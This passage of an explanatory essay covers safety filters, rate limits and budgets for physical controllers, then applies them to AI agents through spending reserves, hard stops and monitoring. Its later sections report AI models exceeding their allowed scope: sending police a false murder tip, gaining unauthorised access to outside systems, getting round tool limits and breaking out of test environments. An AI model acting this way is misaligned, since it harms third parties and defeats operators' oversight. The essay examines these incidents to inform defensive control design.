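| No limit | 25 m | 25 m |
| 16 m/s³ | 30 m | 34 m |
| 4 m/s³ | 44 m | 63 m |

At 40 metres from the wall, a car with the 16 m/s³ limit can still stop in either case, but a car with the 4 m/s³ limit can stop only if it is already braking at about 0.8 m/s² or more.

The filter must include this delay in its calculation. Suppose a designer adds the 16 m/s³ limiter after a filter that assumes instant braking. If the car is coasting when the filter starts an emergency stop 25 metres from the wall, the car hits the wall at almost 9 m/s, even though both components worked as designed.

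Integral control barrier functions deal with this by treating the current action as part of the state, so the filter chooses how fast to change the action. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) warns that it may be possible to satisfy a condition on the state and a condition on the action separately but not together. This happens, for example, if avoiding the wall requires harder braking when the brakes are already fully on.

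### When no permitted action is safe enough

A filter is *infeasible* in a state if no permitted action satisfies its condition. Infeasibility is the main practical difficulty with barrier functions, and it often comes from choosing h without considering actuator limits.

*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) illustrates the problem with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. A natural choice is h = z - τv, where z is the gap, v is the speed and τ is the desired time between the cars. Suppose τ is 1.8 seconds and a car travelling at 30 m/s comes up behind one travelling at 10 m/s. At a gap of 54 metres, h is zero. The gap is closing at 20 m/s, so keeping h from falling requires braking at 20/1.8, or about 11 m/s², which is impossible if the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s².

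The car needs only 25 metres to match the other car's speed, so it is not about to crash. But even under full braking it will briefly break the 1.8-second rule, so the filter has no valid action to output. Braking slightly earlier solves this. Under full braking, the gap falls short of the rule by at most 2 metres, so a filter that requires 56 metres in this situation always has a permitted action. With openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², the filter would have to require 81 metres.

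This calculation is a special case of a method that Ames and colleagues describe. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, that stays within the actuator limits, and defines h as the smallest safety margin the system would have during that manoeuvre. Under mild assumptions, h is a valid barrier function because the backup manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition.

Disturbances and uncertainty use up control authority too. If a slope or a tailwind may cancel 1 m/s² of braking, the first car's stopping distance rises from 25 to 28.6 metres. *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (2025) shows how to keep a variable between two moving bounds despite disturbances and a limited input, but assumes that the actuator has enough authority to do so. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*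 (2026) adds safety margins to account for the plant's unknown parameters. These margins are largest at the start, when the controller has the least information about the plant, so the filter needs the most authority then.

Feasibility is much easier to prove when the action has no limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) considers a plant whose action sets its acceleration, with an ellipse of forbidden positions and speeds. With unlimited action, a short algebraic test shows that the filter has a solution at every state outside the ellipse for any α. This result does not carry over to an ordinary car, because its braking force is limited.

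A designer can also let the filter break its own condition, subject to a penalty. *Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy with a filter that requires a measure of error to keep falling. The filter enforces the actuator limits strictly, but it can miss the error condition by an amount called the *slack variable*, which is heavily penalised. This way the filter always finds an action, but its guarantee lapses whenever the slack is above zero. In the cruise control example, that shortens a generous gap by two metres, but for the car approaching the wall it may mean a collision.

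### Barrier functions, reachability and backup controllers

A barrier filter needs little computation while the plant runs, but somebody first has to find h. Two other methods avoid that search.

*Reachability analysis* calculates the largest set of states from which the plant can stay safe. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin that will occur if the controller acts as well as possible from then on. If g(x) is the current margin and f(x, u) is the next state, then

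V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}.

The system can stay safe from any state where V is zero or more. A computer can solve this equation on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) puts the practical limit of even the best grid methods at about six continuous variables.

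A filter can decide when to switch to a backup controller using only a simulation. Before each step, it predicts the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. It accepts the action if the simulated system stays in acceptable states and ends in one known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

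According to Hobbs and colleagues, the backup controller does not have to be reliable. If it fails to find a safe manoeuvre after the next step, the plant follows the last one that passed the check. The guarantee comes from the check, so even a neural network can propose the manoeuvres. A longer simulation can find more recoverable states, but it is also more sensitive to noise and model errors.

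| Method | Model | Disturbances | Computation | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Equations for how actions change h | Worst case shrinks the set | Difficult search for h beforehand, small optimisation at each step | The plant stays in the chosen set, which may be much smaller than necessary |
| Reachability | Any model that predicts the next state | Calculation can assume the worst at every step | Exponential in the number of state variables, done beforehand | The plant stays in the largest set that the limits allow |
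| Backup controller | Accurate simulation of the backup manoeuvre | Simulation must cover a range of outcomes | One or more simulations at each step | The plant can always complete a safe backup manoeuvre |

Hobbs and colleagues compared barrier filters with backup switching on the braking problem and found similar results. The barrier filters kept slightly further from the wall because of the α term. Backup switching jumped between full acceleration and full braking, which can wear out actuators and alarm passengers.

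The system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot switches to a backup controller that always flies the same manoeuvre. It acts when the predicted recovery path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. So in a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash.

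### A filter for racing drivers

Intervening only at the last moment suits a fighter pilot who seldom needs help, but it can startle a driver who is always close to the limit. Oh and colleagues at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute studied this with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator.

The simulated car was far too complex for a grid. Its controller received 133 numbers at each step, including speeds, tyre slip and distances to the edges of the track. The researchers instead trained a neural network for over three weeks to estimate Q(x, u), the value V that remains after taking action u in state x. Their filter chose the action closest to the driver's that satisfied

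Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

with γ at least 0 and below 1, so the safety margin could shrink by no more than a fixed proportion per step. This is the barrier condition for a controller that acts in discrete steps. A second filter used the same network but took over completely when V reached zero.

Each person drove for ten minutes with the gradual filter, the last-moment filter or no filter. The steering, throttle and brake inputs had the same fixed range in all three groups, so the group with no filter shows how safe the car was with fixed limits alone.

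Drivers using the gradual filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. The filter intervened more often than the last-moment filter, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%. But it changed the drivers' inputs less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on inputs that ran from -1 to 1. Drivers also felt more in control with it. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and lap times did not differ significantly among the three groups.

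However, the filter did not significantly reduce collisions with other cars, perhaps because training treated the opponent as part of the environment rather than as an adversary. Assuming the worst about an opponent would have made overtaking impossible, since any car alongside might swerve.

d’Oleire Uquillas, in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*, a summary for Princeton's AI blog, writes that the filter lets a driver "skim the edge, but never cross it". The study supports a weaker claim. Its proof assumes that Q is exact, while the filter used a learned estimate, and Oh and colleagues say that the theoretical guarantee depends on whether that estimate is valid. The good results are strong evidence about ordinary drivers on this track. They are weaker evidence about a policy that looks for the network's mistakes.

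### What a clamp and a filter need to know

Filters need a model, a measurement of the state and computing power at every step, while a clamp needs only a constant to run. But the designer of a clamp still needs a model to show that the constant keeps the state safe.

A filter can even be less sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the designer wants to keep the settling plant x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) between -5 and 5. A clamp of 0.5 does this. So does a filter that permits actions of up to 1 as long as the predicted next state is between -5 and 5. Under various faults, the largest possible deviation is:

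| Fault | Clamp of 0.5 | Filter with actions up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| The true factor is 0.95, not 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| The sensor reads 1 too low | 5 | 5.9 |
| The sensor always reads 0 | 5 | 10 |

Under the clamp, model error accumulates over many steps. The filter measures the state at every step, so only one step's error matters. A broken sensor affects the filter but not the clamp, which does not use the sensor. The filter also reduces performance less. Moving the plant from 0 to 4 takes 16 steps with the clamp and 5 with the filter.

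On an unstable plant, the filter needs a margin for model error. If the true factor in the first example is 1.15 instead of 1.1, the edge of the recoverable set is at 6.7, and a filter that allows deviations of up to 9 lets a hostile policy push the plant past that edge. A filter that allows deviations of only up to 5 would still hold the plant within 5.3.

Errors about control authority are especially dangerous. Suppose the road is wet and the first car can brake at only 4 m/s², but its filter is set for 8. The car now needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the policy holds that speed, the filter starts to brake too late, at 45 metres with α = 1 and at 30 metres with α = 4.

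### Filters on the history of actions

A limit can also depend on the actions the policy has already requested. Designing such a limit requires a model of the system, but enforcing it does not require measuring the state, so an attacker cannot defeat it by falsifying sensor readings.

The plant with a = -0.9 shows the advantage. Under a fixed clamp of 1, alternating pushes drive it almost to 10, and keeping it within 1 would require a clamp of 0.1. If a filter instead sends the plant the average of the last two requests, alternating requests cancel out, and no sequence of requests between -1 and 1 can move the plant further than 1. A steady push of 1 still passes at full strength, but the filter adds a delay of half a step.

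In *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a design method. They had found that fixed caps were sometimes too strict for the controller to do its job. Their filter is a small linear system with its own memory, placed between the controller and the actuators. They model the filter and the plant as one system. A solver encloses that system's reachable set in an ellipsoid and chooses the filter so that the plant's part of the ellipsoid lies within the safe set.

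A filter that blocked everything would pass this test, so the solver must also keep the filtered actions close to the requested ones. The difference between them must not exceed γ times the requested action at any frequency. A small γ preserves performance but may leave the solver without a solution.

The method assumes an accurate linear model and a plant that settles by itself. It is most useful when dangerous requests differ in frequency from useful ones. If the worst input is a constant push, as with a = 0.9, the filter has to weaken sustained pushes, even though the controller may need them to hold the plant at its target.

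### Cumulative budgets

A designer can treat a cumulative budget's running total as a state variable. Hobbs and colleagues do this with fuel in a model of a spacecraft manoeuvring near another. The remaining fuel falls in proportion to the size of each thrust, regardless of direction, and must never drop below zero.

Treating the total as a state also shows when a budget is dangerous. If the policy uses all the fuel while the spacecraft is on a collision course, it has stayed within the budget, but the spacecraft can no longer avoid the collision. The filter must therefore reserve enough fuel to reach a safe orbit where the spacecraft can stay without thrust. For a plant that is unstable at zero action, no finite reserve lasts forever, so a budget should apply only to the policy, not to the controller that keeps the plant stable.

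In automated insulin delivery, a controller uses a glucose sensor to adjust the dose from a wearable pump. Insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours after delivery, so doses that are each reasonable can add up to a dangerous amount. Some systems therefore cap both the rate of delivery and the total insulin still active in the body.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pump gives one dose an hour, that 70% of the active insulin remains an hour later, and that the controller always requests the maximum. The caps are 2 units per hour and, in the last two columns, 3 active units:

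| Hour | Dose, rate cap only | Active insulin | Dose, both caps | Active insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Long run | 2 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The second cap still permits a quick response in the first hour but cuts the sustained dose by more than half. Its allowance also never resets. If the limit were instead 6 units per four-hour block, a faulty controller could give 2 units an hour in the last three hours of one block and the first three of the next, and reach 5.9 active units.

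Even a cap on active insulin has to depend on the state. If each active unit eventually lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L and the person eats nothing, 3 units bring a reading of 10 down to 4, roughly the bottom of the normal range. From a reading of 7, the same 3 units bring it down to 1, which is life-threatening. A safer rule caps active insulin at (G - 4)/2, where G is the current reading, which permits 3 units at a reading of 10 but only 1.5 at 7.

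This rule is a safety filter and shares the weaknesses of other filters. If the person is more sensitive to insulin than the model assumes and each unit lowers glucose by 3, the permitted 3 units bring a reading of 10 down to 1. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove any, so the controller cannot actively raise glucose, which is the direction of control that matters most. The running total also excludes any insulin the person injects by hand and does not record.

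## Limits on AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, for example to query a database, send a payment or start a server. It reads the result of each call before choosing the next one, so the model is the policy in a feedback loop, and everything its tools can affect is the plant. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security firm Mandiant, describes companies moving within a year from AI tools that look things up for people to agents that carry out whole workflows and adjust live systems. Operators restrict these agents with limits much like those on a motor, but the guarantees these limits provide are much harder to calculate.

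### From motor commands to tool calls

The main limits correspond as follows:

| Limit on a controller | Counterpart for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude limit | List of permitted tools, cap on each transaction | Refunds of at most $50 |
| Rate limit | Cap on calls per unit of time | 60 calls a minute |
| Cumulative budget | Spending cap | $500 per task |
| Safety filter | Check of each call against current data | No refund for an unpaid order |
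| Takeover by a backup controller | Halt order | Staff stop the agent and finish the job by hand |

As with a motor, a short program outside the learned part can enforce the limits. It forwards the calls that comply and rejects the rest, whichever model makes them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this idea to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers. It assumes that an attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what inputs, and requires every safeguard to hold even then. The same safeguards cover an agent that does harm by mistake.

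Of these limits, the rate limit differs most between controllers and agents. On a controller, it caps the change from one output to the next, while on an agent it caps the number of calls in a given period. An agent's rate limit can still cause harm through delay. If an agent requests 100 calls and the limit is 10 a minute, the last call runs about ten minutes after the agent looked at the data. By then, an order it meant to cancel may have shipped.

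Most effects of software actions also last until somebody reverses them. Transferred money and deleted records don't come back on their own, so an agent's actions usually add up as in the plant with a = 1, where a cap on each action only delays the harm. Operators can make some effects expire automatically. If an agent may start one server a minute and each server shuts itself off after an hour, no more than 60 run at once. Without the shutoff, up to 1,440 could be running after a day.

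### Actions without a natural size

Halving a motor's torque roughly halves the force it exerts, but most tool calls have no comparable measure of size. The command to delete a database table is just as short whether the table holds test data or a company's only record of its orders.

Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, or forbid this entirely, but they cannot allow every number except zero, which switches the program off. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a rule that inspects the content of each request. It stops agents from setting the number to zero, deleting programs, or changing the parts of the system that run the agents themselves. The last restriction guards against an agent editing its own limits.

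Even this rule's threshold suits some programs better than others. If a busy service normally needs 100 copies, running one may be almost as bad as running none. A better rule would depend on the current load, as a safety filter depends on the system's state.

In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent has to propose deletions rather than carry them out, so that a person can review them, and the system keeps a history from which to restore the old version. Making actions reversible enlarges the recoverable set, much as a stronger rescuer does for an unstable plant. The design also restricts which capabilities an agent can combine. Serious harm usually requires an agent that reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data or powers, and can send information out or change something. Removing any one of these for a session sharply reduces what an attacker can do. The design is plausible,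 but Narasimha reports no measurements of how often attacks succeed against it or how much it slows the system down.

When each agent has its own spending limit, the total possible loss also grows with the number of agents. A company that lets 50 agents spend $100 each can lose $5,000, and every new agent adds another $100. A shared budget caps the total, but only if the program that tracks it handles one request at a time. Otherwise, two agents can both read that $100 is left and both spend it.

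The largest gap is in modelling the plant. An engineer can write equations for a car, but nobody has equations for how a customer or a police department responds to a message, so nobody can calculate the reachable set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which this mattered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had planned for that network but deliberately left internet access on, so the agent's permitted connections reached much further. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

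### Pricing each action against a reserve

If actions have no natural size, an operator can assign them one. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) does this with a method from insurance. The operator sets a reserve, and each risky action uses an amount equal to the estimated loss it could cause beyond that of a safe alternative, plus a margin for error. Suppose the reserve is 700 units and the agent requests a refund that would use 300. The refund goes through and 400 units remain. If the next request would use 450, the agent can take only the safe alternative.

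The alternative depends on which of seven classes the action belongs to:

| Class | Example | If the reserve is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | Runs anyway, at no charge |
| Addition | Save an internal note | Runs anyway, at no charge |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | Runs anyway, at no charge |
| Reversible change | Update an address | The system shows the change without making it |
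| Destructive change | Delete an account | The system records the request |
| Large payment | Issue a refund | A person receives a draft to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | The agent pauses and a person decides |

An action that fits several classes goes into the one that is hardest to reverse. A payment that also commits an outside party therefore counts as an external commitment, because the operator alone cannot cancel the other party's obligation. The line between small and large payments does not depend on how much reserve remains. Small payments don't use up the reserve, so their total needs a separate limit. The design partly addresses this by treating a refund split into five smaller ones as a single refund.

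The agent never holds the passwords to the payment system or the database. A separate program checks the action's assigned risk, subtracts it from a risk budget that all agents on the same account share, and issues permission for that exact action. The permission lapses if the relevant data change before the action runs, for example because an order has shipped. If a request is unclear, the program considers up to five plausible readings and assigns the request the highest risk among them, so that vague requests do not count as safe.

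The guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose the loss from each action s exceeds its price with probability at most α(s), and the bounds α(s) add up to at most α. Total losses can exceed total prices only if the loss from at least one action exceeds its price, which happens with probability at most α. The total loss therefore never exceeds the reserve, with probability at least 1 - α.

This bounds the money lost rather than the number of calls, and it holds for any sequence of actions. However, it assumes that the prices are high enough. For 50 actions and α = 5%, each price must cover the loss 999 times in 1,000. Estimating such a rare loss takes a lot of data on similar actions, and an agent may take actions for which no such data exist. Chen leaves a direct test of this assumption to future work.

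The first set of results comes from a simulated customer-service desk with five scenarios, including a routine refund, a suspicious refund and a request to delete an account. *Authority released* is the share of the agent's requested actions that went through, weighted by class and amount:

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
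| Reserve of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Reserve of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Reserve of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The fixed cap prevented only 5% of the loss. A reserve of 700 let slightly more through and halved the loss. This supports pricing actions by their possible harm instead of applying one threshold to all. However, the test has only five scenarios and one setting of the fixed cap, and Chen designed both the losses and the prices.

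The simulation also penalizes refusing legitimate requests, since otherwise a system that blocked everything would look best. The smallest reserve still has the lowest loss in these figures, so the penalty is too small to justify a larger reserve by itself. An operator would have to decide separately how much the extra authority is worth.

A second test used a real database. Chen recorded 360 sequences of requests from three language models, then replayed them under different reserves. Deleting a table required about 6,400 units. With a reserve of 6,250, no destructive request went through, and the average loss was $227. Raising the reserve by 4%, to 6,500, let destructive requests through in 53% of the sequences and increased the average loss to $947, close to the average of about $1,075 without any control. A budget either allows or blocks a single irreversible action, so an operator has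 to know how many units the worst action requires before choosing the budget.

The need for human approval limits how far such a scheme can grow. Chen also ran the controls on 30 public recordings of an agent serving customers of a simulated shop. Of the agent's 212 tool calls, 43 needed a price. A reserve of 250 per conversation admitted 21 of them, and a reserve of 1,000 admitted 40. At the same rates, a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would have about 7,300 refused requests to review each day under the smaller reserve and 1,000 under the larger. If a person spent two minutes on each, the smaller reserve would require about 30 full-time reviewers and the larger about four. Reviewers who approve almost everything may also stop looking closely, as Koopman argues of drivers who supervise a reliable car.

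### A $50,000 bill in under an hour

An operator can cap an agent's spending without using a pricing model. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a case from research by Google Cloud and Mandiant in which such a cap was evidently missing. A global financial company had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and given it direct access to read and change its billing databases.

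*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent failure that involved no attack. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

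That is about 250 calls a minute at $3.33 each, or $833 a minute. If the agent spent evenly over a full hour, different limits would have had these effects:

| Limit | Calls made | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $10 on each call | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| Cap of 60 calls a minute | 3,600 in the first hour | $12,000 in the first hour |
| Alert at $500, with a person stopping the agent 20 minutes later | 5,150 | $17,200 |
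| Automatic stop at $500 | 150 | $500 |
| Automatic stop after 10 calls on the same record | 10 | $33 |

The cap on each call has no effect because every call costs less than the cap. The rate limit slows the spending, but the bill would still reach $50,000 in a little over four hours. Only the last two limits stop the spending without anyone watching. Even 150 calls might have damaged the billing databases, which a spending limit does not protect. Read-only access would have protected them, but a person would then have had to make the corrections.

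An *alert* notifies a person that the agent has crossed a threshold but leaves the agent running, whereas a *hard stop* blocks the next call. Cloud customers can easily confuse the two, because providers may use "budget" for a threshold that blocks nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who obtained an Australian consultant's forgotten access key and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill was about 2,600 times the consultant's budget and far exceeded a $1,400 spending cap.

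Even a limit that actually halts the agent is of little use if it relies on late information. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an incident in May 2026 in which an agent ordered $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure within 24 hours, and reports warnings that billing data lag by about a day. At the accounting agent's rate, a one-day lag would cost $1.2 million.

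The remedy is to check the agent's actions rather than the bill. InfoQ (2026) traces the May incident to a single credential that could order any infrastructure, with no spending limit. It recommends giving each agent workload its own cloud account, with permissions that block expensive types of server, so that a costly request fails. It also recommends alerts that trigger when an agent starts a server or calls a model, because budget controls react only when charges reach the invoice.

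An agent's behaviour can also trigger a hard stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model trained to recognise certain events, that flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can catch harmful actions that cost no money, which a spending counter would miss, but it can also misclassify an action, so it cannot give the same guarantee as the counter.

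Stopping an agent can also be risky. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two systems may leave some records in both and others in neither. If an agent restarts servers to keep a website running, the website may fail when the agent stops. The operator has to design the task so that an interruption at any point leaves the system in an acceptable state, or have someone ready to take over. The same requirement applies to an aircraft that needs constant control.

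### How long a problem goes unnoticed

When a person has to order the stop, the harm depends mostly on how long the problem lasts. If an agent causes harm at a constant rate r, the total is

harm = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, then monitors them closely during internal use. A companion post, *Control Room*, describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

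At the accounting agent's rate of spending, the 35 seconds it takes to stop the model would cost $486, but they begin only once somebody has decided to stop it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims to raise an alert about suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. At the same rate, an agent would spend $25,000 in half an hour. Halving the time to notice and decide would therefore save $12,500, compared with $243 from halving the time to stop.

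Faster detection takes a lot of computing power. The monitoring system reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored model uses.

Automatic rules can stop a model without waiting for a person to decide. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November post, says that training runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has gone online. OpenAI also built the central system so that model output stops if that system fails. Automatic stopping suits research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and computing power.

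An agent can complete a harmful action before any halt order arrives. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in a police form and falsely claimed to have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out purchases, destructive submissions, giving personal details, and opening or signing in to accounts, but did not forbid submitting forms in general.

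An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fake murder tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The harm was small because the police department had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who check such information. No limit on the agent provided that protection.

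A rate limit would not have prevented the tip, since one form was enough to send it. It also would not have given anyone useful time to step in. No one noticed for 72 days, so if Anthropic had capped the test at one form a day, the model could still have sent 72. Keeping the total to about ten would have required a cap of one form a week, which would make most tests impractical. If a rule had treated every form on an outside website as an external commitment and required approval for each, a person would have seen the tip before the model sent it.

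The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but the incidents show that limiting one route to data or a server does not protect it if an agent can find another. A motor clamp avoids this problem because the motor receives commands only through the clamp.

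More serious incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. In August it identified records that the search had missed, and these revealed the fourth case, from January. A wider search of 481 million records found no other case of similar or greater severity. This result is reassuring about the number of serious incidents, but a search seven months after an incident is too late to stop the agent while it is acting.

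### What a limit is worth when agents become more capable

Limits on individual actions arguably lose value as agents improve. A cap of 60 calls a minute allows 28,800 calls in an eight-hour day. A weak agent may waste most of them, while a stronger one can complete large projects with the same number. If each call achieves ten times as much, the operator has to cut the number of calls tenfold to keep the same bound on the total effect, which removes the benefit of using the better agent.

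A more capable agent can also plan over many steps. Random errors seldom produce the worst sequence of permitted actions, but an agent that plans well may find it while pursuing a harmful goal, or a good goal with harmful side effects. A solver found the sequence that crashed the simulated platoon in much the same way.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem with a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. Many safeguards block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve a sensitive one, but OpenAI argues that monitoring actions one at a time is not enough when a model works alone for days or weeks. The company added monitoring of whole sequences of actions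 before restoring limited access.

In Chen's database test, the average loss without controls was $988 with gpt-4.1-mini and $1,226 with the newer gpt-5.4-mini. The extra loss came mainly from scenarios in which a dangerous action had an ambiguous safety justification. This shows that the same permissions can be riskier with a newer model, though a difference between two small models is weak evidence of a trend.

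The same test also supports the other side, because with a reserve of up to 5,250 the loss was zero for all three models. The program refused every priced action, whichever model requested it. Replays cannot show how a model reacts to a refusal, since the recorded requests never change, so Chen also ran three models live on a database. The controls again prevented all losses at low budgets. The models made different numbers of further requests after the first refusal, but those requests were subject to the same limit.

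Both arguments can be right because they concern different quantities. A limit keeps its value best when it applies directly to the loss that the operator wants to avoid:

| Limit | What it bounds for any agent | What can still grow with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid account with $500 | The operator's bill | What the agent achieves with $500 |
| Read-only access to a database | Changes to the data | What the agent learns from the data |
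| Backups that the agent cannot reach | Permanent loss of the saved data | Disruption and leaks before the restoration |
| 60 calls a minute | The number of calls | The effect of each call |

A prepaid account would have limited the accounting agent's bill to $500, however capable the agent was. It would not limit losses to other people, which may be far larger than the agent's own spending, since a false accusation costs almost nothing to send.

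All of these bounds assume that the limit itself holds, which is harder to ensure with a more capable agent. Podala Narasimha trusts the software that isolates the agent and checks its requests. Chen excludes stolen credentials and attacks on the program that carries out the actions. An agent that can defeat those parts is no longer limited by the budget. The evidence on how well they hold is mixed. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model broke out of a test environment that used the company's own isolation tools. Models did exploit environments that staff had misconfigured, but they did not compromise outside systems. The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test and breached systems at the AI platform Hugging Face.

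A limit can also be missing without anyone noticing. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The operator therefore has to test the limit on the running system, for example by attempting a forbidden connection before the agent starts.

After the incidents in its October report, Anthropic chose to limit models' access rather than the number of their actions. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic can no longer use these evaluations to see how a model behaves on the live web, but as long as the connection really is off, no model in them can submit another form to a police department.
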